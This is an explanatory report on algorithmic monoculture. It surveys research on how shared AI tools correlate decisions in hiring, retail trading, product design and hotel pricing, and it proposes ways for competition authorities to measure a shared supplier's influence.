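Rivals can make the same decisions without competing any less. Two employers that screen applicants with the same software may compete for the same few people, and investors who consult the same chatbot may each rush to sell before the others do. The harm in these cases comes from them all overlooking the same information or making the same mistake at the same time.

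### Two employers, one screening tool

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives a hiring example that, scaled to 100 applicants, has two firms with 25 jobs each. Half of the applicants are highly productive, but the firms can't see which ones. Everyone applies to both firms and is equally likely to prefer either. Each firm's AI agent scores the applicants by reading either their CVs or their cover letters. The score is 1 for a highly productive applicant and 0 for anyone else, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. CVs and letters are equally informative, and their errors are independent.

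If both firms' agents read CVs, the firms see the same scores and make offers to the same 50 people, and 69% of those they hire are highly productive. If one agent reads letters instead, 73% are. Applicants then have two chances to impress a firm, so each firm can set a higher bar and still fill its jobs, making offers to about 31 people instead of 50.

That suggests firms should avoid their rivals' tools, but a shared tool may be better than anything a firm has of its own. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied this choice with two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that both can use. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two mild conditions, there is always some more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt whatever its rival does,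 although both would hire better people if neither adopted it. One condition is that when two independent rankings put different people first, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that the second firm to hire does better when the first used a worse ranking.

For example, in the labour market of 100 applicants, suppose the firms read different documents and a vendor offers both a tool whose errors are 16% smaller than the firms' own and independent of them. The table shows the share of each firm's hires who are highly productive.

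| | Firm 1's hires | Firm 2's hires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both firms use their own agents | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Only firm 1 uses the vendor's tool | 77.4% | 72.0% |
| Both use the vendor's tool | 72.4% | 72.4% |

Each firm does better with the tool whatever the other does, yet both end up half a percentage point worse off than they started. This happens only when the tool's errors are between about 15% and 18% smaller than those of the firms' own agents. With a smaller improvement, a firm whose rival used the tool would prefer its own agent, and with a larger one, both firms would gain from sharing the tool.

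*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, by Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), bounds such losses (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper). The price of anarchy is the value of the best possible set of hires divided by the value of the worst set that firms could reach by each choosing its own source of advice. The paper proves that it is at most 2, for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private sources. In the example it is only about 1.03, because the best arrangement, in which only one of the two firms uses the tool, gives an average of 74.7%.

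The proof compares the best set of hires with the set the firms reach. Suppose at least half the value of the best set lies in people whom an earlier firm has already hired when their firm in the best set chooses. Then the firms' hires include those people and are worth at least half as much as the best set. Otherwise, at least half the value lies in people who are still available. Each firm matched with one of them in the best set could do at least as well as hiring that person by switching to the source it uses there. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms' hires must already be worth at least half as much as the best set.

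### Who gains and who is shut out

Independent judgment can become more valuable when there are many firms. In the model in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), an applicant whom all firms score separately gets a job if their best score clears the bar. If very large errors are rare, the best score becomes almost perfect at separating strong from weak applicants as the number of firms grows, even if each score is poor. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), Peng and Garg later proved the opposite for errors that are often extreme. The best score then gives almost no information about the applicant, and hiring comes close to a lottery.

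Successful applicants are better off when firms share a tool. In Peng and Garg's model, everyone hired under a shared algorithm gets their favourite firm, because an applicant who passes at one firm passes at all of them. In the example with 100 applicants, when the firms read different documents, only about a quarter of those hired have two offers and about 63% get the firm they prefer. Hedden and Raghavan add that people with several offers may be able to bid up their wages, although most research on this concerns people who already have a job. If they're right, employers that share a screening tool compete harder for the applicants who pass it.

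The more common worry about shared hiring algorithms is their effect on the people they reject. Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, cites a World Economic Forum estimate that more than 90% of employers use automated systems to screen applicants. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 3 million people who sent 4 million applications to positions that all used one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would produce. The excess over chance matters more than the 4% itself, because if ten unconnected screeners each rejected 70% of applicants at random, about 3% would still be rejected by all ten.

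Hedden and Raghavan doubt that sharing a hiring tool leaves more people without work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without whether or not the firms share a tool. A firm that loses its first choice to a rival moves down its list, so one firm's runner-up may get a job at another. With separate tools, a person whom every firm ranks second can still get no job.

This reply works for jobs because the number of vacancies is roughly fixed. Loans and discounts are different, since a bank that wrongly turns down one borrower doesn't have to lend to another instead. In Jo and colleagues' pricing model, more customers went without the product when the sellers' errors matched, and no other customers replaced them.

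A shared tool can also change who is left out. In Bommasani and colleagues' data, 25.87% of applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on their group by US employment discrimination standards. An adverse impact doesn't prove that the software misjudged anyone. But a tool that consistently underrates one group breaks an assumption behind the limit of 2 on the price of anarchy, which is that every source of advice is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the loss then has no fixed limit. Hedden and Raghavan note one advantage of a shared tool, which is that auditors have only one system to check.

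Hedden and Raghavan also argue that sharing a tool hurts firms only when it leaves them with less information. In their simulation, each firm scored 1,000 applicants with some error. Firms made the best hires when a shared tool averaged all their scores. They did almost as well when each used its own scores, and worst when they shared a tool that had only one score per applicant. To match the averaging tool, a vendor would have to collect everything that its clients now find out separately, and Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical.

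The objection to sharing one tool that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is about learning. Suppose the first few people hired from an unfamiliar background happen to do badly. A tool that always recommends whoever looks best will stop recommending people like them, so it will never get the evidence that would correct its mistake. If several tools learn separately, one of them may see better early results and keep recommending such people. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 successive choices between two options of unknown quality. Taken together, separate groups that saw only their own results found the better option more often than one group that saw all the results.

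### How alike the models are

These models compare firms that use the same tool with firms that use independent ones, and two different language models fall somewhere in between. Kim and colleagues found that language models often share wrong answers on exam questions. They also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared some of the ratings with ones they made themselves. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different developers correlated at about 0.65, and sharing a developer did not significantly change the correlation. On exam questions, when Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, though Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two.

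They then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants in unrelated ways, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none, compared with 75% when all the firms used the same model. Some of that 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

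When simulated firms competed to fill single vacancies, they hired the strongest people by using the latest model from each developer. Those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the lost variety. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

People make correlated errors too. Hedden and Raghavan cite studies in which hiring managers overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Ballestero and colleagues cite a study by Houser, Wang and Rao in which language models' judgments of CVs were more alike than those of human resources professionals.

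Ballestero and colleagues tested whether language models can act differently from one another when they have a reason to. They distinguish primary algorithmic monoculture, which is similarity by default, from strategic algorithmic monoculture, in which agents become more or less similar in response to incentives. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a number. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others would get a reward for matching another participant or for differing from one. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

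| | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models matched more often when rewarded for matching than when rewarded for differing, but copies of the same model were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Their written reasoning was usually sensible. When they had to differ, they looked for obscure answers, but copies often found the same one. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy lowered matching by only 2 percentage points. Asking it to write out 100 answers and pick one at random lowered matching further, to 12%. Google's Gemma 3 matched its copy 93% of the time even when rewarded for differing.

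The two employers in the hiring example face the same problem with only two options, CVs or letters. Even agents that chose at random would read the same document half the time, which would lower the average quality of hires to about 71%. Naming cities is also very different from judging applicants, and most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages themselves don't carry over to hiring.

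In this experiment, using different models reduced unwanted matches from 27% to 8%. Other tests show no such benefit. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 firms whose AI agents chose among 20 haulage companies every day for 30 days. On the first day, agents running GPT sent between 34 and 38 of the 50 loads to the same haulier, which was also the most common first choice of Claude and Gemini. Dividing the firms among the three AI suppliers had no clear effect on market concentration. Telling the agents how much room each haulier had left cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus.

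No city is a better answer than another, so models that differ slightly will name different ones. One haulier had a low price and a good record, and every model could detect this. Switching model suppliers seems to help when models are choosing arbitrarily, and much less when they are all responding to the same facts. Agents crowding onto the favoured haulier also raised its prices, although the hauliers were competing as usual, and the higher prices then pushed agents to try cheaper newcomers.

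### Trading on the same advice

Crowding is more dangerous in financial markets because traders who sell together push the price down for one another. In 2023 Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that AI could make investors herd because they get the same signal from one base model or data supplier. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) lists similar warnings from the European Securities and Markets Authority, the Bank for International Settlements, the Financial Stability Board, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England. A later section covers the power of some regulators to designate a supplier as critical to the financial system.

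The best-known laboratory evidence suggests that language models herd less than human traders, meaning that they less often ignore their own information to copy others. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, repeated an experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded an asset of unknown value, this time using four language models, two of them versions of Claude. Each trader had a private hint about the value and could see what earlier traders had done. The models followed their hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They ignored their hints and reacted to past trades in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and in those cases the models traded against the crowd.

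The models relied on their own hints even when earlier trades were worth learning from, which sometimes lost them money. When Hansen and Lee explained how to maximise profit, the models copied others when that was profitable, though still not readily. The behaviour was also sensitive to wording. When the colours were reversed, so that red meant a probable high value and green a probable low one, the models made very few sensible trades.

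But this experiment gives every trader its own hint. Investors who get their hints from the same model will all trade the same way even if each follows the hint it gets. Hansen and Lee say their definition of herding excludes both collusion and this kind of monoculture.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured the part that Hansen and Lee leave out. They gave seven language models 64 trading situations and, for each model, removed the part of its trades that the gap between the price and the asset's true value explained. The remainder isn't always a mistake, since a trader may have good reasons to respond to other things. If it has variance v and correlation ρ between any two models, the variance of the average across N models is

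(1 − ρ)v / N + ρv

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimate v at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which implies a ρ of nearly a half. Averaging over eight models brings the variance down to about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if the models were independent. The correlation was higher between more capable models, while having the same developer made no significant difference.

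They also simulated a market in which the true value of an asset jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced more of the random traders. Then the researchers gave every model the same eight comments in each round, all saying that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. The gap between price and true value now grew as more models traded, until it reached five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so part of this result comes from the models following instructions. Even so, the experiment shows how traders that stabilise a market can destabilise it when they share a source.

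He compared real stock trading during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same times of day on the previous five trading days. Trading volume by retail investors (individuals trading for themselves) fell by 5.6% during outages, so some were evidently using ChatGPT to trade. Prices also moved together less. The strongest common pattern across the market explained 11.4% of price movements during outages and 17.0% at other times. Volatility fell by 9%, and the market-wide part of it fell by more than a quarter.

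When ChatGPT was working, heavy selling by retail investors predicted that prices would fall over the next 15 minutes, but the falls reversed within days. This suggests overreaction, because well-informed selling would have moved prices permanently. Trading was also more expensive when ChatGPT was available, perhaps because fewer retail investors were willing to buy what others were selling.

Some drop in volatility during ChatGPT outages is expected because fewer people trade. But market-wide volatility fell about twice as much as firm-specific volatility, which fits better with investors acting less alike. The evidence that retail investors traded in the same direction is weaker. If ChatGPT had pushed them all to the same side, the gap between their buying and selling should have narrowed during outages, but it didn't change significantly. The study had no data on what investors asked,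 what ChatGPT told them or which accounts used it.

He also cites studies, including an earlier one of ChatGPT outages by Cheng and co-authors, that found retail trading becomes more informative with generative AI. Both findings could be right if ChatGPT improves the average investor's decisions but makes the remaining mistakes more alike. There is also field evidence from cryptocurrency markets. According to Ballestero and colleagues, Cao, Wang and Yang (2026) found that algorithmic monoculture emerged there as traders gained access to generative AI.

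Professional investors may be exposed as well. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) describes a model by Meng and Chen in which systemic risk rises more than proportionally with the share of investors using AI. They tested it on the holdings that large US investors report to regulators. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) examines whether traders whose models encode the market in similar ways could forecast differently in normal times but alike under stress. If so, a regulator that compared forecasts only in calm periods would miss the risk.

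### When products become more alike

In product design, acting alike can make firms compete harder. Turegeldinova, Amralinova and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as a Centripetal Technology* that generative AI makes standard designs cheap and original ones relatively expensive, so products converge on a common template and customers care less about which one they buy. Generative AI also lowers the cost of each unit but raises fixed costs, such as computing power and access to models.

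The running example shows what this does to prices. Let s be the number of sales that move to the rival when a firm raises its price by 1. The original example has s = 1, and in general firm 1 sells

12 − (1 + s)p1 + s × p2

units, which makes the competitive price 12 / (2 + s). If the firms colluded they would still charge 6 and earn 36 each, however similar their products were. The last column shows how patient they would have to be to keep that price through tacit collusion.

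| Sales that move to the rival (s) | Competitive price | Each firm's profit | Discount factor needed to sustain a price of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 32 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 0.64 |

Customers gain at first, because the price halves as the products converge. But if each firm also has fixed costs of 25 per round, both lose money when s reaches 4, and one has to leave. The survivor would then charge 6.

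In the many-firm version of Turegeldinova and colleagues' model, fewer firms can survive as AI improves, but prices keep falling because the remaining firms sell such close substitutes. Prices can't keep falling for this reason if only one firm is left. They also find that firms adopt more AI than is in their joint interest, because each considers its own savings and ignores how much its adoption makes products more alike.

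Making products more alike has an ambiguous effect on collusion. Firms gain more from colluding, because competing would leave them with lower profits, but collusion is also harder to sustain, because a firm that undercuts its rival wins more customers.

Direct evidence is mostly limited to marketing. Turegeldinova and colleagues describe a study by Liu, Wang and Yang of Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023. Similarity between restaurants' social media posts fell by 2% to 15%, and customers engaged with the posts more. However, the study doesn't show that customers had come to see the restaurants themselves as interchangeable, or that prices had changed.

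Whether better AI makes products more alike may depend on how the AI improves. In a model by Zhang, Chen and Guo, which Turegeldinova and colleagues also describe, AI that produces more polished content makes products easier to substitute and intensifies price competition, while more creative AI can soften that competition by increasing variety.

Sharing a model could therefore raise prices through pricing advice and lower them through similar products, even in the same industry, and theory doesn't settle which effect is larger. Turegeldinova and colleagues suggest measuring both how far prices exceed costs and whether firms can still cover their fixed costs. A competition authority that looked only at prices could miss that many firms were about to leave the market, and it could wrongly suspect collusion if it looked only at how similar the products were, even when firms were undercutting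 each other.

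## Measuring a supplier's influence over a market

A competition authority can't study every market in which rivals use AI, so it needs a way to find the few where a shared supplier could matter. The supplier's share of the model market is a poor guide, though it is the easiest figure to find. Published shares disagree widely, and even an accurate one wouldn't measure the supplier's influence over the market in which the rivals compete.

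### Who leads the model market

The most widely quoted figures come from investors in the suppliers. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), by the Anthropic shareholder Menlo Ventures, puts Anthropic at 55% of business spending on model APIs, up from 40% a year earlier, with OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, an earlier survey of large companies by the OpenAI investor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave OpenAI about 56% of their spending on models. Each investor found the company it backs in first place. The surveys differ in date and respondents, so this doesn't prove bias, but a competition authority shouldn't rely on either one alone.

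Shares of usage are very different. On OpenRouter, in which Menlo has also invested, DeepSeek handled 26.5% of text requests in the week beginning 19 October 2026 and Anthropic 5.5%. In the week ending 22 November, two DeepSeek models processed 80.4 trillion of the marketplace's 210 trillion tokens, or 38%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). DeepSeek's models are cheap, so heavy use brings in little money. For coding on OpenRouter, Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22% of spending and DeepSeek's most-used model for 5.2%, according to Liu's *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一* (2026). OpenRouter's figures also exclude what firms buy directly from developers or through the big clouds.

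A third method is to count paying firms. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, which sells spending software to businesses. In October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Only 56.8% paid any AI supplier, so at least 28.6% paid both, which is half of the firms that paid for AI.

| What the figure counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
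| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business spending on APIs, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | – |
| Large companies' spending on models, earlier survey (a16z) | – | 56% | – |
| Requests on one marketplace, October 2026 (OpenRouter) | 5.5% | 18.5% | 26.5% |
| Ramp customers that pay the supplier, October 2026 (Kharazian) | 44.8% | 40.6% | – |

Adding the squares of Menlo's three shares gives an HHI among suppliers of at least 4,067, while OpenRouter's request shares give about 1,630. The US merger guidelines' threshold for a highly concentrated market, 1,800, falls between the two. Ramp's figures can't be used to calculate an HHI, because a firm that pays two suppliers is counted twice.

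Market shares reported for different years may not measure the same thing. Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic at 32% and OpenAI at 25% in mid-2025, and according to a footnote these were shares of usage, not spending. The same report gave OpenAI 50% at the end of 2023, which *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) presents as a share of spending. Dubach notes in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* that three widely cited figures for the size of the whole market in 2025 differ by a factor of 40, and argues that none of them is wrong.

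Even a perfect measure of a supplier's share of AI spending would mostly reflect software development. Kharazian reports that engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. A supplier could lose every hotel and hardware shop in the country as customers with little change in its share of spending.

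Identifying a supplier's clients is also hard, because many firms get its models through a cloud company. Sales through cloud companies made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026).

Concentration among suppliers affects what firms pay for AI, which is separate from how hard those firms compete with each other. If 100 towns of equal size each had their own supplier setting prices for every hotel there, each supplier would have 1% of the national market and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) would be only 100. Yet every hotel would share a supplier with all its local rivals.

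### Adoption inside one market

The adoption rate of a supplier's tool within one market at least covers firms that might compete with each other. Harrington's test and the study of American rents both rely on this measure. But it is only as good as the definition of "use", and definitions vary widely.

*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several measures of AI adoption. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, and 55.9% of Ramp's customers paid for AI in September 2026. Both figures are far above the Census Bureau's 18% from the previous winter. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's figure as more than half of "all businesses", although the figure covers only Ramp's customers. None of these figures would help a competition authority examine four hotels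 in one town, because it would need to know which of them use a model to set room rates.

An adoption rate can count either hotels or their sales. Suppose four hotels have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a town's hotel sales. If the two largest use the same AI tool, its adoption rate is 50% by number and 70% by sales. If the two smallest use it instead, the rate is 50% by number and 30% by sales. Neither measure depends on whether the managers follow the tool's advice.

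### An overlap index

The MHHI delta from the common ownership debate suggests a way to combine these things. In place of the profit weight, an index for shared models could use the share of pricing decisions in which both firms carry out the same model's recommendations:

overlap index = sum over all pairs i, j of si × sj × dij

Here si and sj are the two firms' market shares in percent and dij is that joint delegation, from 0 to 1. Each pair counts twice, as in the MHHI. This is an illustration, not an established measure.

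Say the hotels with 40%, 30% and 10% of the trade all let one supplier's model set their rates, and the hotel with 20% sets its own. The index is

2 × (40 × 30 + 40 × 10 + 30 × 10) = 3,800

The town's ordinary HHI is 3,000. Adding 3,800 gives 6,800, which is what the HHI would be if the three hotels merged. The index therefore equates full delegation to one model with a merger, which overstates the loss of competition unless the model maximises the three hotels' combined profit. If the model recommends the competitive price, the index is still 3,800 even though competition is no softer than before.

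An authority could correct for this by multiplying the index by the weight that the model puts on the other hotels' profits. With a weight of 0.1, the 3,800 becomes 380. Estimating that weight takes a study as elaborate as Calder-Wang and Kim's, which still couldn't estimate it precisely. So the index measures exposure to a shared adviser, which may or may not be harmful.

The index depends heavily on how often the hotels follow the software's advice and whether they follow it at the same time. If each of the three hotels follows the advice half the time, independently of the others, both hotels in any pair follow it a quarter of the time, and the index drops to 950. But managers may overrule the software on the same days. Suppose half the days are quiet, and all three hotels follow the advice on those days and set their own rates on busy ones. Each hotel still follows the advice half the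 time, but the index is 1,900 because they follow it on the same days. An authority would need dated records to tell these cases apart, because each hotel's average override rate is the same in both.

### How far clients follow the advice

Even with dated records, the measurement depends on what counts as following a recommendation. RealPage's acceptance rate, for example, is about 45% if a rent must be within 1% of the recommended rent to count as a match, and about 85% if it can be within 5%. If the three hotels accepted recommendations at the same rates as RealPage's clients, and independently of one another, the overlap index would be about 770 with the 1% threshold and about 2,750 with the 5% threshold.

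A better measure asks how far the advice moved the price:

(price charged − price without advice) / (recommended price − price without advice)

If a hotel would have charged 100, the software recommends 110 and the manager settles on 108, the result is 0.8, because the price rose by 8 of the recommended 10. A 1% rule would record a rejection, since 108 is more than 1% below 110, even though the recommendation raised the price by 8. Another hotel might charge the recommended 110 because its manager had already picked that price. The 1% rule would record an acceptance, though the software changed nothing.

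It is hard to know what managers would charge without a vendor's recommendations. The vendor could find out by withholding them for a random selection of rooms or dates and recording the prices managers set. Without such a trial, a low override rate could mean that the software influences managers or that it recommends prices they would have chosen anyway.

Token use is a rougher sign of delegation. Menlo reports that agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now generate 80% of OpenRouter's tokens. That shows people are delegating more work, but much of it is programming, and a long coding job uses far more tokens than a decision about a hotel room rate.

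### Could clients leave?

A supplier may also have influence because its clients can't easily replace it. The evidence is mixed. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, two-thirds of its revenue from the previous six months. It is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

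Yet few customers switch suppliers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites a survey in which 11% of corporate teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the supplier they already used. Firms tend to add suppliers instead of replacing them. Consistent with this, half of Ramp's AI-buying customers pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), written for investors, argues that coding tools become so embedded in a company's systems that the company keeps them even when a rival has a better model.

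*State of AI* (2026) found that models on OpenRouter with a 10% lower price had only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, and took this as a sign of pricing power. But this compares different models, and the more expensive ones are often better, so it probably understates how strongly customers would react if one supplier raised its price.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that a small number of leading developers doesn't imply lasting market power, because cheaper developers match the best models about six months later. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, worry that a few companies could extend their power from chips and cloud computing into models, which a company's share of any single market wouldn't show. This disagreement matters a great deal for the price of AI but less for the price of a hotel room, since a hotel may follow every pricing recommendation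 even if it could cancel its subscription tomorrow, or ignore them all despite a five-year contract.

Switching costs matter if the supplier cuts off clients that don't follow its advice, as in Harrington and Ortner's model. That threat is serious if nobody else has the supplier's data, but not if clients can switch to any of a dozen similar models.

### Three hotel markets

Hard cases show how much the measures disagree. Suppose each town has four hotels of equal size, and any hotel with pricing software follows every recommendation it makes.

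In the first case, a supplier has 60% of national sales of hotel pricing software but promises never to serve two hotels in the same town. In the second, a supplier has 3% of national sales and serves all four hotels in one town. In the third, two suppliers each have 10% of national sales and serve two hotels apiece in the same town, and one trained its model to copy the other's.

| Case | Share of national sales | Adoption rate in the town | Overlap index in the town |
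| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large supplier, one hotel per town | 60% | 25% | 0 |
| Small supplier, every hotel in town | 3% | 100% | 7,500 |
| Two suppliers with near-identical models | 10% each | 50% each | 2,500 by supplier, up to 7,500 by behaviour |

The large supplier ranks first by national share, but its clients hardly ever compete for the same guest. The small supplier contributes 9 points to the national HHI but sets every room rate in the town. An authority that screened by national share would wrongly investigate the large supplier instead of the small one.

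The overlap index handles both cases only if the authority has defined the market correctly. If the large supplier's clients are conference hotels that compete for the same national events, an index of zero in every town would badly understate the overlap.

The index doesn't handle the third case well. Counting suppliers gives 2,500, because two pairs of hotels share a supplier. If the copied model always makes the same recommendations as the original, all six pairs effectively share an adviser and the index should be 7,500. If the two models make the same recommendations in half of all decisions, it should be 5,000.

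Contracts won't show which figure is right, because a supplier's name is a poor guide to how alike two models are, as Kim and colleagues' results showed. An authority would have to send both models the same pricing requests, with realistic figures for each hotel, and check whether they miss the most profitable price in the same direction. Copying also complicates Goldstein and Salib's case for fast followers. A cheap imitation limits what the leading developer can charge, but if its maker trained it on the leader's answers, its pricing advice won't be very independent of the leader's.

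### The old fault in a new index

The original study of common ownership and air fares had a problem because its measure, the MHHI delta, contains market shares, which depend on prices. The overlap index has the same problem because it contains the same shares.

In the earlier example, firm 2 improves its product and firm 1's price rises from 3.4 to 4. If both firms follow one model that always recommends the competitive price, the overlap index rises at the same time, from 4,352 to 5,000, although the model has not softened competition.

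The index can also fall just as harm begins. Suppose half the firms in a market of many small firms follow one supplier's tool. While the tool recommends the competitive price of 4, its users sell half of all units and the index is about 2,500. If the tool then starts to maximise its users' joint profit, they charge 4.68 and the other firms charge 4.10, so some customers move to the cheaper firms. The users' share of units falls to 46% and the index falls to about 2,130. Someone comparing prices with the index over this period would wrongly conclude that sharing a tool lowers prices.

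If every firm delegates to the same model at the same rate, controlling for the HHI doesn't help, for the same reason as with the MHHI delta. Using market shares from before any firm adopted the tool helps more, because the index then changes only when delegation does. But firms also choose whether to delegate, and a hotel may hand over its pricing because business is booming and the manager has no time. An authority can use the index to decide which markets to investigate, but not to establish why prices rose.

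### Agreement that shared facts don't explain

Another approach uses firms' decisions instead of their contracts. If a shared model influences two rivals, they should act alike more often than the facts they both face would explain.

Suppose two hotels each raise their rates on 30% of days. If they decided independently, they would make the same choice on 58% of days (both raise on 9%, neither on 49%). If they actually make the same choice on 80% of days, that looks like strong evidence of a common influence.

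But one day in five is a festival day. Each hotel raises its rates on 90% of festival days and 15% of other days. Two hotels that knew about the festivals but otherwise decided independently would agree on 82% of festival days and 74.5% of other days, or 76% of days overall. The excess agreement is therefore 4 points, not 22.

Any shared fact that the authority doesn't know about, such as a coach company that phoned both hotels, would make the remaining 4 points look like the model's influence. Accounting for too much causes the opposite error. If both hotels got a demand forecast from the model and the authority treats that forecast as a fact, it removes the influence it is trying to measure.

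Researchers can check a supplier's influence by comparing pairs of rival hotels that use the same model with pairs in similar towns that use different models, since festivals and coach parties affect both. If models from different developers make similar mistakes, however, the comparison will understate how much AI in general makes hotels act alike. Agreement between rivals also doesn't show whether their prices are high or low.

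### Updates and outages

A model update can be a useful natural experiment, as the fund managers' merger was in the airline debate. Developers choose release dates mostly in response to one another, so the dates should be unrelated to hotel bookings. One update can also reach clients in hundreds of towns at once.

This example uses towns with two hotels each, and the numbers below are invented. In some towns, both hotels use an AI assistant whose vendor switches it to a new model on 1 March. In others, only one hotel uses the assistant, and in the rest, neither does.

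| Town | Rate before | Rate after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither hotel uses the assistant | 100 | 102 | 2 |
| One hotel uses it (that hotel's rate) | 100 | 105 | 5 |
| Both hotels use it | 100 | 109 | 9 |

Rates rose by 2 without the assistant, so the update added 3 where only one hotel in town was a client and 7 where both were. Like the isolated petrol stations in Germany, the lone clients show how much of the rise may come from better forecasts.

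Not all of the extra 4 comes from softer competition, because a hotel normally raises its rate somewhat when its rival does. In the two-firm example, a firm's best price rises by a quarter of any rise in its rival's. That reaction alone would turn an effect of 3 into 3.75, leaving 3.25 to explain.

Such a study needs daily rates and rooms sold for each hotel, rates for rivals that don't use the assistant, some measure of costs, and a record of which model version produced each recommendation. Booking sites could supply many of the rates, but probably only the vendor has the version records.

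The version records matter because clients often don't switch on the release date. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* describes how developers keep selling an older version, unchanged, under a dated name. On OpenRouter, a leading version's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from other developers take about four-fifths of the loss. So a hotel that buys direct access to a model may switch months after a release, or move to another supplier. If it switches because its prices weren't working, the problem of choice returns.

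Forced model changes are better to study. Developers stop serving old versions, typically about sixteen months after release, but few clients still use them by then. The best events are probably those in which a vendor replaces the model inside its product for every client on the same day. Because new models arrive almost continuously, the study should cover a few weeks around the change rather than a whole year.

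An outage removes the advice for a few hours instead of changing it, as in the study of stock trading when ChatGPT was down. Researchers can use outages to estimate how much firms delegate to the software, without needing access to anyone's logs. If a group of hotels normally makes 40 rate changes in an afternoon and makes 10 while the software is down, the software probably accounts for about three-quarters of the usual changes.

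Outages are less useful for measuring the effect on prices. When pricing software fails, it may leave the last price in place, so even a hotel that depends on it completely could show no change. A failure at a large cloud provider may also affect rivals that use different models, and an outage caused by heavy use is not random. Even if the shared model raised prices, an increase that took months won't reverse during an outage of one afternoon.

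## When a shared supplier should draw scrutiny: current law and possible thresholds

Even if one supplier's software sets every hotel's rates in a town, an authority must show that the supplier or the hotels broke a law. In the United States, rivals can legally share a supplier, follow its advice and charge high prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so whoever sues has to show who agreed to what.

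### One program, two courts

Hotels on the Las Vegas Strip and casino-hotels in Atlantic City used the same pricing software, made by Rainmaker and sold since 2019 by its owner, Cendyn. Guests sued in both places, alleging that the hotels accepted 90% of the software's recommendations, but one group lost on appeal and the other won.

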